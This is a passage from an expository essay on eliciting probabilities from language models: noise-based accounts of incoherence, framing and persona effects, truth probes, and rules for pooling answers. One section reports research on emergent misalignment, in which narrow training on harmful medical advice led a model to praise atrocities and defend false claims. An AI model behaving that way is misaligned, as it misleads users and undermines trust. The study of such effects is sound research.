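Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same shrinkage toward one half without any misreading. On their account, people recall or imagine N cases and combine them with a prior expectation, which has the effect of adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it does not. Someone who imagines a single throw at a coconut, and imagines it hitting, would put the chance of a hit at 1 if they went by frequency alone. With β = 1, they put it at 2/3. The average report is

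(Np + β)/(N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, a p of 0.9 again gives 0.82. The two formulas are identical if d = β/(N + 2β), so we cannot determine N and β separately from average reports. For example, N = 4 and β = 0.5 would give the same result. But the accounts differ over whether the shrinkage is a fault. Zhu and colleagues consider it a sensible precaution because it makes estimates from small samples more accurate, though somewhat less coherent.

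Both accounts predict which laws of probability the average reports will obey. The table covers the case where people judge combined events such as "A and B" with the same noise, or the same number of samples, as single events.

| Law | Probability theory plus noise | Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | holds | holds |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | holds | holds |
| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = P(A) | left side too high by d | left side too high by d |
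| P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) = P(A or B) | left side too high by 2d | left side too high by 2d |
| P(A given B)P(B) + P(A given not B)P(not B) = P(A) | holds | usually fails if A and B are related |

Every report contains one d, so in the second, third and fourth rows the left side is too high by d for each report it has beyond the number on the right. The first row differs because its right side is a fixed number. Its two reports add up, on average, to (1 − 2d)(p + 1 − p) + 2d, which is 1.

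Costello and Watts tested the second row on 83 people's estimates for pairs of weather events. The two sides differed by only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale, although the same people rated "A and B" above one of its parts in 49 percent of cases. The prediction was less accurate in a second experiment with 66 people, where the difference was −3.90 points and a similar expression that should also have been zero came to 3.82. Costello and Watts stress that the two together average −0.01, but this is because the errors are in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Their other predictions did better. Expressions that should have been too high by 2d were off by almost exactly twice as much as those that should have been too high by d. Estimates of each person's d from different expressions also agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79.

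The last row is where the two accounts part, and it is the law that Potash tested. For Costello and Watts, people judge a conditional probability by counting noisily and taking a ratio, and the noise cancels when they multiply back. In the Bayesian sampler, people shrink conditional probabilities like any others, and the left side then differs from the right by

d(1 − 2d) × [P(A given B) + P(A given not B) − 2P(A)]

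Zhu and colleagues checked this with two pairs of closely related descriptions of English weather, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". Across four versions of the law and both pairs, seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. But the evidence from the full spread of people's answers was mixed, and favored the Bayesian sampler only if we assume that people draw few samples.

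Under the formula, a coherent belief can also produce inconsistencies that vary from item to item. For the textile plant, a d of 0.1 would give a direct answer of 0.346 and an implied figure of 0.335, but with other probabilities the direct answer would be the lower of the two. A lasting residual like Gemini's therefore does not prove that the beliefs are incoherent. But a constant d cannot explain Potash's results, because it would also distort the simpler items that stated every probability, which all seven models solved almost exactly. The shrinkage would have to depend on how vague the evidence was or how many steps the question required.

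### Correcting a biased report

If d is known, anyone can undo the shrinkage:

p = (average report − d)/(1 − 2d)

We can calculate d from the answers to linked questions. Suppose a model's credences are 0.70 that by the end of the year regulators will have approved the drug, 0.50 that they will have approved it and pharmacies will stock it, and 0.20 that they will have approved it but pharmacies will not stock it. If d = 0.1, the average reports are 0.66, 0.50 and 0.26. The last two sum to 0.76, which exceeds the first by 0.10, the value of d. With this value, the formula converts the three reports back to 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20.

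This calculation assumes that the belief is coherent, so it cannot be evidence of coherence. Some value of d would account for almost any excess. The assumption gains support only if other groups of questions, which could have given a different value of d, give the same one. The correction also magnifies any noise left in the average, by a factor of 1.25 when d is 0.1 and 5 when d is 0.4.

It is also unclear whether the corrected number is always the belief. If Costello and Watts are right, a person who read their memories accurately would report 0.9, so it is a natural candidate for the belief. In the Bayesian sampler, people know the 0.9 only through a few samples. They would reasonably bet at the number they report, so arguably the report is their credence and the 0.9 describes only the process that supplies the samples. The two accounts predict the same average reports for most questions,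 so we cannot tell from those averages which reading is right.

### Evidence from language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the human pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2. They asked about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. The models' deviations from the laws of probability grew with the number of extra reports on one side, as people's do. Larger models deviated less. When the models were asked the same question five times, their answers varied most for probabilities near one half and least near 0 and 1, as people's do.

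Zhu and Griffiths suggested that training a model to predict the next word makes it act somewhat like a Bayesian sampler. Their derivation assumes that the model truthfully reports an underlying probability, so it is not evidence that one exists. The pattern of deviations is also weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, someone who answered every question with the same number would deviate in a similar way without having an opinion about any of the events.

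More recent language models do not clearly follow the human pattern. GPT-5's near-perfect record on negation fits both accounts, but fits ordinary coherence equally well. Imannezhad and colleagues found that early models based on quantum probability, in which the order of two questions can matter, fit GPT-5's answers as a whole better than later versions that add noise.

Li and colleagues report averages for the commercial model Jev that allow a more exact test of shrinkage. Exactly one of the three labels applied to each text, so coherent answers must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for both "not X" and "either Y or Z". Jev averaged 0.380 for "the label is X", 0.674 for "not X" and 0.624 for "either Y or Z". Shrinkage with d = 0.14 predicts 0.380 for the first and 0.620 for the other two, so it fits the "either Y or Z" answers well but not the "not X" answers.

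Individual answers fit the shrinkage model worse than the averages do. With d = 0.14, no average report could be below 0.14 or above 0.86, but Jev sometimes answered 0.01 or 0.99, and its answers barely changed when Li and colleagues repeated a question. The correction formula would turn an answer of 0.01 into a probability of −0.18. For Qwen3.8-27B, even the averages don't fit. The probabilities computed from its first token averaged about 0.24 for "the label is X", further from one half than the 0.33 that coherence requires.

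Another approach is to look for a coherent probability inside the network. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, asked Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, about rolls of dice and recorded its internal activations at the end of each question. They then trained a second network to compress these activations into a few numbers. The compressed forms of questions about an event and its negation had to differ only in the sign of the first number, just as the log-odds of an event and its negation differ only in sign. The training used neither the correct probabilities nor Gemma's own answers.

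When this first number was converted into probabilities, those for a new question and its opposite had a sum that differed from 1 by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.14 for Gemma's written answers. But the training had rewarded sums close to 1. The recovered probabilities were also no more accurate than the written ones, and dividing each pair of written answers by their sum gave even better coherence at similar accuracy. The activations clearly carry information about the probabilities, but this experiment doesn't show whether Gemma has a coherent belief that its answers distort.

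### Averaging, correcting or giving up the single number

In the drug case, a user could first ask about approval and non-approval in many wordings. If the answers, originally 0.60 and 0.55, then averaged, say, 0.53 and 0.47, the original sum exceeded 1 mostly because of noise, and averaging was the right response. A bias that pulls both answers toward one half could still remain, because it leaves their sum at 1. The user would need other linked questions to detect it.

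Suppose instead that the averages stay at 0.60 and 0.55. More repetition will not help, and neither psychological account applies, because both predict that the two averages sum to 1. A constant bias toward "yes" would fit, and if the model adds 0.075 to every probability, its credences are 0.525 and 0.475. But some constant bias would fit any two answers, so the user has to test the same 0.075 on another question. They could ask for separate probabilities that the drug will be approved, rejected or still under review at the end of the year. If each answer is 0.075 too high, the three will sum to 1.225. That result would support the correction, because the answers could have summed to something else, and would make 0.525 a reasonable estimate of what the model believes.

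If the three answers sum to 0.90, the lean is wrong. The user can try a more complicated rule, perhaps with a separate lean for each form of question, but every added adjustment makes the rule easier to fit and less informative. With a separate adjustment for every question, any set of answers is compatible with any belief. If no simple rule predicts the answers to new questions, the reasonable conclusion is that the answers don't come from a single underlying probability.

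## Which answers should count: framings and personas

Asking whether several answers come from one underlying probability makes sense only if they answer the same question on the same evidence. The user therefore has to decide which of a model's answers meet that condition before pooling them. Two prompts about the same drug can differ in four ways, and each needs a different treatment.

| What the user changes | Example in the drug case | What should happen to the answer |
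|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | Asking about non-approval instead of approval | The implied probability should stay the same |
| The evidence | Adding that an advisory panel voted against the drug | The probability should change |
| The speaker | Asking for the view of a skeptical reviewer | It may change, because it may describe the reviewer |
| The task | Offering a bet on approval | The credence should stay the same, but the choice may also reflect an attitude to risk |

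The implied probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45 conflict because they come from questions that differ only in wording, so anyone who wants a single number has to account for both. The reviewer's 0.30 and the investor's 0.80 come from prompts that change the speaker, and they may accurately represent what those two characters would believe. If so, averaging them with the other answers would mix the model's own beliefs with those of characters it is playing. None of the four answers comes from a bet, so an aversion to betting cannot explain why they differ.

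Some prompts are hard to classify. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes three similar kinds. The user can tell the model that they come from a certain country, ask it to answer as a person from that country, or ask it to predict how such a person would answer. In the drug case, these would be "I am a skeptical reviewer", "Answer as a skeptical reviewer" and "What probability would a skeptical reviewer give?"

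The last of these is a question about reviewers, and the correct answer is whatever such reviewers say. A model could have a credence of 0.60 in approval and correctly predict that a skeptical reviewer would say 0.30. "I am a skeptical reviewer" may be evidence about the drug, since the user has perhaps read many applications and doubts this one. It is much better evidence than the idle remarks that shifted answers in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. The model can take "Answer as a skeptical reviewer" either as a request for a prediction or as an instruction to look harder for weaknesses in the file, which might improve its own estimate.

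### Probabilities of descriptions

Psychologists call it description invariance when equivalent descriptions of an event get the same probability. People violate it systematically. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

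P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose someone gives "approved" a support of 6 and "not approved" a support of 4, so they put the probability of approval at 0.60. If the drug isn't approved by the end of the year, regulators have either rejected it or are still reviewing it. Someone who reads "rejected or still under review" thinks of reasons for each, and might give each a support of 3. Their probability of approval then falls from 6/10 to 6/12, or 0.50, although they have learned nothing new. In support theory, a general description never has more support than its parts combined. Spelling out the parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can therefore raise an event's judged probability and lower that of its alternative.

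The theory also predicts when separate judgments will sum to more than 1. With two possibilities, both judgments use the same two supports, so the probabilities sum to 1. With three, people compare each possibility with a vague "anything else", which gets too little support. If "not rejected" and "no longer under review" each have a support of 7, then rejection and a continuing review, with supports of 3, each get a probability of 0.30. Adding the 0.60 for approval gives 1.20. Support theory therefore allows the probabilities of three outcomes to sum to more than 1, but it doesn't allow the answers for approval and non-approval in the drug case to sum to 1.15.

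If language models followed this theory, it would be hard to say which wording should count. Averaging over many descriptions would not give a neutral answer, because the average would depend on how many ways of failing the user had listed. The general question also may not get the better answer. A list of possibilities contains no new evidence, but it may remind the person of something they had neglected, which makes it more like a useful hint than a rewording.

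*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) discusses a later finding by Steven Sloman and colleagues that contradicts the theory. They found that people can judge an event less probable when its description is unpacked into untypical examples. An average over descriptions would then depend on which examples the user chose, as well as how many.

Li and colleagues tested two of the theory's predictions on the commercial model Jev and on Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation summed to nearly 1, while its probabilities for the three labels summed to more than 1 on 159 of 160 texts. These results seem to fit the theory, but Li and colleagues trace both to one simple bias. Jev rated each statement of the form "the label is X" about 0.047 too high, and the first sum includes one such statement while the second includes three. By contrast,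 Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels summed to only 0.71 on average.

The unpacking prediction failed for both models. "Either Y or Z" was predicted to receive the higher probability because it spells out what "not X" leaves general, but Jev gave it 0.050 less on average, and Qwen 0.063 less. These results are no evidence that unpacking raises a language model's probabilities. Both models violated description invariance, since their probabilities for the two descriptions of the same event differed on average by 0.060 for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen. Both favored "not X" on average, so the differences were not just random variation.

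### Gain and loss framing

The best-known framing effect in people concerns gains and losses. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in seven models, using 240 invented scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In each, someone considers a risky step, such as a treatment or an investment. One version gives the chance of success (say, 80 percent) and the other the chance of not succeeding (20 percent). The model had to recommend the step, advise against it or answer "uncertain".

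The recommendation changed between the two versions in 32.4 percent of cases. It switched between yes and no in only 0.63 percent. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, changed its recommendation 63 percent of the time, and the other six models did so 22 to 33 percent of the time. Models also rated the step as riskier in the loss version, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. This difference was largest when success was unlikely.

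These results show that the model's advice is inconsistent, but they provide little evidence about its credences. The prompt included the probability, so the model didn't need to estimate it. The recommendation changed, but it also depends on how much weight the model gives to failure and how sure it has to be before it commits itself. A small change in either can turn "uncertain" into "no". A user who inferred a probability from each answer would therefore attribute two beliefs to the model when it may have only one.

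The loss frame gave the models only a weak reason to change their recommendations, because both versions of the prompt gave the exact probability and the same facts. In other settings, a model that has learned from human writing might reasonably become more cautious when it sees a loss frame, since people often mention the chance of failure as a warning. When Zhang and colleagues put the probability into one standard form, the recommendation changed in only 6.7 percent of cases, down from 34.2 percent in the same test. Someone who wants to pool answers can likewise standardize the questions before asking them.

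### Evidence at first and second hand

Sometimes a small change of wording changes the evidence. If we see wet ground and people with umbrellas, we infer that it has rained. We become less sure if we learn that there is a water-splashing festival nearby, but our confidence should fall by less if we only hear someone say so. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) uses this example to introduce an experiment on how models revise probabilities. Each item had a short description of a scene, a statement about it, and two further sentences, one making the statement more likely and the other less likely. In separate calls, the model gave a probability for the statement before and after reading one of the further sentences, which began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

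Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings. In all of them, information presented as something learned moved the probability in the right direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller when the same information was presented as hearsay. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a sentence that counted against the statement lowered its probability by 24.7 points when presented as something learned, and by 16.5 points when presented as hearsay.

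The two answers rest on different evidence, so the differences between them are not inconsistencies, and averaging them would be a mistake. Nobody knows how large the discount should be, since the source of the items records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. But sensible discounting doesn't explain everything hearsay did, because mild distrust of a source is a reason to change one's mind less, not to change it in the opposite direction. In the three configurations that Jhang examined most closely, hearsay made the probability move in the wrong direction more often. The share rose from 9.2 to 11.7 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 16.3 to 22.1 percent for OLMo-2, a small open model.

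The experiment also varied the number of estimates requested, which should not have mattered. For the same event and evidence, some prompts asked for one probability and others asked for five estimates with weights, which Jhang then averaged. Asking for five reduced Qwen3-8B's average movement from 18.6 points to 10.7, a much larger difference than the 2.0 points between fact and hearsay. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the average fell only from 25.3 to 22.8. The number of estimates requested should therefore be treated like a change in wording, and a pool that mixes the two formats will contain some disagreement unrelated to the evidence.

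### A mixture of speakers

Answers given in character raise a harder problem, because it is unclear how much each character should count, if at all. One proposal takes the weights from the model itself. On *the persona selection model*, a language model learns to predict text by working out what sort of person is writing it, and it still does this when it writes the Assistant's replies. The probability of an answer is then

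Pr(answer | prompt) = Σ Pr(persona | prompt) × Pr(answer | persona, prompt), summed over personas

The probability that a model replies as a certain kind of speaker and gives a certain answer is the probability that the prompt gets a reply from that kind of speaker, multiplied by the probability that such a speaker would give that answer. Suppose the model replies as a skeptical reviewer with probability 0.4 and as an enthusiastic investor with probability 0.6. If the reviewer always answers 0.30 and the investor always answers 0.80, the average of many replies is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.80, or 0.60.

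This is attractive for pooling because the user no longer has to choose the weights. An unweighted average of characters' answers would favor whichever characters the user happened to think of, whereas the mixture weights each character by the probability the model assigns to it. The plain question would then have a special status after all, because its answer would draw on every character in those proportions.

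These weights reflect who is likely to be speaking, but a likely speaker may be wrong. As in Dragonevskiy's example of the two authors, the style of a question can change the answer without being evidence. If the user writes in the slang of an online investors' forum, the model might assign probability 0.9 to the speaker being an investor, and the average answer would rise to 0.75. The essay on the persona selection model describes a real case. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it stated that the United States has 38 states. According to the essay, the training raised the probability that the Assistant is a character from the 19th century. That is a reasonable guess about who uses such names, but it is not evidence about the number of states.

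A user could replace these weights with weights based on accuracy, for instance by checking how well the reviewer and the investor predicted past approvals, but the result would be a forecast rather than the model's own view. Asking the model which character is more likely to be right doesn't avoid the problem, because some character, presumably the Assistant, has to answer that question too.

The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any way of dividing speakers into personas, even an arbitrary one, and its truth is no evidence that a model contains distinct characters. If a reviewer answers the plain question on some occasions and an investor on others, repeated replies should jump between 0.30 and 0.80, and none should be 0.60. Andrews and Sarkar's model showed no such jumps, giving the same probability in all five repetitions of nearly every question. Either one speaker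 dominates when the question is plain, or the model mixes the speakers' probabilities before it writes a number.

### When personas change the forecast

In several experiments, personas have changed a model's estimates surprisingly little. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) reports the largest, in which GPT-4o predicted inflation, growth and unemployment for 50 past rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The model answered as 2,368 different economic experts, each with a short biography, and also 100 times per round with no persona.

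The personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. The average error with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). Their answers also varied little. For next year's inflation, the typical standard deviation among the personas was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters. Pooling 2,368 such answers is hardly different from asking once, and the large number of personas would make the result seem better supported than it is.

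The experiment shows that a job description adds little, but it leaves open what an attitude adds, so a skeptic and an enthusiast might still disagree about the drug. Iadisernia and Camassa discarded any biography that expressed an opinion, counting phrases such as "skeptical of" and "optimistic about" as signs of bias. Every persona also received the same recent economic data and the central bank's latest press release, which may have left little to disagree about. The answers were single figures for quantities such as inflation, not probabilities.

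In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for the likelihood of everyday events, such as traffic being worse than usual after an accident on the highway. People's ratings of the same item varied a good deal. Eight reasoning models, sampled 30 times per item, almost never varied as much. In a follow-up with 30 items, giving the models personas had limited effects and did not produce the range of answers that people gave.

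*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that one can correct for a persona's effect by subtracting a fixed amount from the log-odds of its answers. For the investor, that amount would be about 0.98, the difference in log-odds between its answer of 0.80 and the plain answer of 0.60. Zhou, Liu and colleagues changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and recorded how far the log-odds of choosing one of two answers moved. They tested small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments.

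The effects followed rules that helped predict responses to new questions, although the evidence for this was strong in only two of seven pairs of models. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, rules relearned from the new prompts predicted better than the old rules in all six pairs they tested. Correcting for the investor's optimism would therefore require new measurements for each wording, and by then the user would already have the plain answers.

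### Whether role-play changes what a model treats as true

The case for leaving out the reviewer and the investor would be stronger if we knew that a role changes only what the model says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for evidence of this inside the network. They had models play ten historical figures, such as Aristotle and Darwin, and five general types of person from past eras. Each character came with two lists of false claims on the same topics, one that the character would have accepted and one that the character would have rejected. The claims Darwin would have accepted included that light travels through a "luminiferous aether".

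Sturgeon and colleagues induced the characters in four ways. The lightest was a prompt describing the character. The second was putting up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life before the conversation. The third was training the model on 300 answers given in character. The fourth, character training, started from a written account of the character's worldview. They trained the model to prefer replies that fit this account, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, here giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated matters.

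The main instrument was a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts, then scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. If playing Darwin made the model treat the aether as real, the score for the claim about the aether should rise toward 1.

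Two further tests looked at behavior. In the challenge test, the experimenters presented a false claim as something the model had said, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model stood by it. In the other test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would use it in its reasoning. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models they used for the characters.

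| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on answers in character identified itself as the character in 98 percent of replies, and a model given only a prompt did so in 100 percent. But when challenged, the trained model usually abandoned the character's false beliefs, often while still speaking as the character. It stood by 65 percent of the true claims that the character would have accepted, so it did not simply abandon every claim that was challenged. With a prompt or a list of biographical facts, the models stood by false claims even less often, and their truth representation changed little.

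Role-play did affect the scores. With every method, the character's false beliefs scored higher than matched falsehoods that the character would have rejected. They still scored well below the true statements, averaging 0.43 after training on answers in character, compared with 0.86 for true claims from the same era.

Character training had a deeper effect. The model defended most of the character's false beliefs and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The probe score moved only part of the way, and less in the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. Emergent misalignment raised the scores most, but the table's rows are not quite comparable. The figure of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, which rose more than any others, while the other two rows are for the characters' beliefs. The scores of neutral falsehoods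 hardly changed. Still, unlike the original model, the misaligned model stood by false claims (56 percent of the time) more often than ordinary truths (35 percent).

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. The persona selection model explains emergent misalignment, like role-play, as a change of character, with training making a malicious or sarcastic Assistant more probable. Both accounts could be right if training can make a character so dominant that its view of the facts replaces the model's original view.

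### What a truth probe measures

The main objection to all such results is that a truth probe may not measure belief. It learns to predict the labels on its training statements, and it can do this using any property that correlates with truth in those statements, such as how often people say such things or how well a statement fits with others. The characters' false beliefs are a difficult case because they are plausible and once convinced educated people. Even before the training on answers in character, they scored about 0.38, far above the average false statement, as one would expect if the probe responded partly to plausibility.

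Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they use "belief" as shorthand for the probe and behavioral results together. They have two main replies. The first is that the probe doesn't just detect what the character would say. They trained another probe to separate the claims a character would accept from those it would reject, and its direction in the network's activations was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The second is that the score predicts behavior. Models stood by about 7 percent of the claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and about 27 percent of those that scored one above.

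The first reply answers a narrower objection than the one about plausibility. A probe could be unaffected by the character's opinions and still track how believable a claim sounds to a modern reader. The second reply is better because it connects the score to something the model does. But the correlation is weak (0.21), and a model might also defend plausible claims more readily. The strongest evidence is the agreement between the tests. Whatever the probe detects, a model that plays Darwin fluently, abandons the claim that the aether exists when challenged, and seldom uses that claim in its reasoning is not behaving as if it believed in the aether.

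Probe scores still can't be pooled with probabilities. A score of 0.43 means that a group of claims falls between the average false statement and the average true one, not that the model has a credence of 0.43 in them. The experiment also used settled facts, on which the model already had a firm view. The model may have no firm view on whether regulators will approve a drug, and in that case a role could have more influence on what it treats as true.

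With that reservation, the evidence favors leaving the reviewer's 0.30 and the investor's 0.80 out of any estimate of what the model believes, since both came from a prompt alone. That leaves 0.60 and the 0.45 implied by the question about non-approval. If a developer had instead put the model through character training as a skeptical reviewer, the reviewer's doubts might have become part of how the model represents the facts, and the model would probably answer the plain question with a number closer to 0.30 as well.

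## Rules for pooling several probabilities into one

Once a user has decided which answers count, they still need a rule for combining them. Researchers have studied such rules since at least the 1960s, mostly with panels of disagreeing experts in mind. Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights w are never negative and sum to 1. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities for each possible outcome, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For a yes/no event, this amounts to averaging the log-odds:

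log(p/(1−p)) = w₁ log(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ log(pₙ/(1−pₙ))

In the drug case, the four implied probabilities of approval were 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.80. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 0.54. The log-odds are 0.41, −0.20, −0.85 and 1.39, which average 0.19, so logarithmic pooling gives 0.55. If the user leaves out the reviewer and the investor, both rules give about 0.53.

The choice of rule matters more when answers are near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.01 and 0.50 pool linearly to 0.255 but logarithmically to about 0.09, because their log-odds are −4.6 and 0, which average to −2.3. The logarithmic pool gives the 0.01 much more influence, which helps if the model had good reason to think the event very unlikely and hurts if the 0.01 was a mistake. An answer of exactly 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0 whatever the other answers are, unless one of them is 1, in which case the pool is undefined.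 Rounding a single answer from 0.004 down to 0 could therefore make the pooled probability 0.

### What each rule preserves

People usually choose between pooling rules by writing down requirements, called axioms, and checking which rules meet them. One axiom concerns new evidence. Suppose a model gives a drug's approval a probability of 0.2 when the question is worded one way and 0.8 when it is worded another way. An advisory panel then votes for the drug, and such a vote is four times as likely if regulators will approve it than if they won't. The user can pool the old answers and update the result, or update each answer and then pool. By Bayes' rule, the vote multiplies the odds of approval by 4, which raises 0.2 to 0.50 and 0.8 to 0.94.

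| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50, then 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.94, then 0.72 |
| Logarithmic | 0.50, then 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.94, then 0.80 |

Logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the update on the evidence comes before or after pooling, because the evidence adds log 4 to every answer's log-odds and therefore to their average. A rule that gives the same result in either order is called externally Bayesian. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) defend this requirement on the grounds that without it, someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose information.

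Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, are less sure that it is desirable. In their example, two equally good judges of horses disagree about whether a horse won yesterday's race, and a newspaper then reports that it did. The judge who expected the win now has the better record and arguably deserves more weight. The statistician Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 that linear pooling gives consistent results if each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave the evidence. Suppose the panel votes in favor in 80 percent of cases where approval follows and in 20 percent of cases where it does not. The answer of 0.2 then implies a 32 percent chance of a favorable vote, and the answer of 0.8 implies 68 percent. With weights of 0.32 and 0.68, the updated answers pool linearly to 0.80, the same result as pooling the original answers with equal weights and then updating.

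Linear pooling does better when the user merges or splits outcomes. Suppose two answers divide the possibilities into approved, rejected and still under review. One gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The geometric averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9, so rescaling raises the probability of approval to 0.56, even though both answers put it at 0.5. This happens because the answers differ on rejection and review, which lowers the geometric averages for those two outcomes, and rescaling moves part of the lost probability to approval. Geometric pooling would have given 0.5 if the user had asked only about approval and non-approval, whereas linear pooling gives 0.5 in both cases.

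A further axiom is that events which every answer treats as independent should stay independent in the pool. Suppose one answer gives approval and a rise in interest rates a probability of 0.2 each, and 0.04 together. Another gives them 0.8 each, and 0.64 together. The linear pool gives each event 0.5 but the two together 0.34, instead of the 0.25 that independence requires. A user who kept treating the events as independent would have two prices for a ticket on both, 0.34 and 0.25, and a bettor could exploit the difference. Logarithmic pooling over the four combinations gives 0.25. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists this as a general property of the rule, called "factorization preservation". But the property does not cover every judgment of independence. Dietrich and List report that neither linear nor logarithmic pooling preserves independence in general unless one person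 has all the weight.

### What the theorems establish

If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only rule that satisfies both unanimity preservation and eventwise independence, a result Dietrich and List credit to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). Unanimity preservation means that if everyone has the same probabilities for everything, the pooled probabilities are the same too. Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities people gave to that event.

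The reason is that the pooled probability of "rejected or still under review" must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of its two parts, whatever the individual answers were. If the pool for each event depends only on the answers about that event, the rule must turn sums of inputs into sums of outputs, and only weighted averages do this while keeping every result between 0 and 1. The weights must also be the same for every event. In the three-outcome example, a user who trusted the first answer about rejection and the second about a continuing review would get 0.4 for each and 0.5 for approval, a total of 1.3.

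Logarithmic pooling has no equally simple characterization. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), it is the only externally Bayesian rule in which the pooled value for each outcome, before rescaling, depends only on the outcome and the probabilities people gave it. Dietrich and List think the extra conditions needed to single it out are technical and not compelling in themselves. Without those conditions, other rules are also externally Bayesian, including versions whose weights depend on the opinions being pooled.

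The two sets of requirements conflict. Linear pooling is externally Bayesian for all possible opinions only if one person has all the weight, a result Elkin and Pettigrew attribute to Albert Madansky (1964). So with more than two outcomes, any rule that preserves unanimity, treats each event separately and is externally Bayesian must always adopt the same person's probabilities.

This conflict matters less for a single model than for a committee. It doesn't arise for one yes/no question, because logarithmic pooling satisfies all four requirements when there are only two outcomes. With more outcomes, the user can avoid this conflict by dropping the ban on dictators. That ban protects committee members from being ignored, but nobody is wronged if a user always relies on the plain question and gives the other wordings no weight. The results would satisfy the remaining requirements, but the user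 would still need a reason to trust the plain wording, which the theorems do not provide.

### Arguments from accuracy

Another way to defend a rule is to show that it brings the pooled probability closer to the truth. For linear pooling with equal weights, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the answers minus their variance. The four answers have a variance of 0.034. If regulators approve the drug, the answers' average squared error is 0.248, so the squared error of their average is 0.214. If regulators do not approve it, the two errors are 0.323 and 0.289. In both cases, the average has a smaller squared error than an answer picked at random has on average. Elkin and Pettigrew report that no other rule guarantees this. The guarantee holds for any numbers that are not all the same, even random ones, so it isn't evidence that the average is anyone's belief.

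Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss the result that, for any pool that is not a weighted average of the individual opinions, there is an alternative that every individual expects to be more accurate. They consider this important when the members of a group have to stand behind the credence ascribed to it, as when a court asks what the board of a company believed. Similarly, one can choose a pool by finding the coherent probabilities with the smallest total distance from everyone's opinions. This gives the linear pool if distance is the sum of squared differences, and the logarithmic pool if it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure based on the logarithms of probability ratios. Choosing between the rules then means choosing between measures of distance, and neither measure is obviously better.

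### Why pooled forecasts are often made more extreme

Both rules usually produce a number between the lowest and highest answers, and for a yes/no event they always do. When forecasters have different evidence, the right number may lie outside that range. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) describes a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip of the coin. An expert who sees heads should estimate the chance of heads at 2/3. If both see heads, the average of their estimates is also 2/3, but the two flips together support 3/4.

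The remedy is to move the average away from the prior, which is the estimate before anyone saw evidence:

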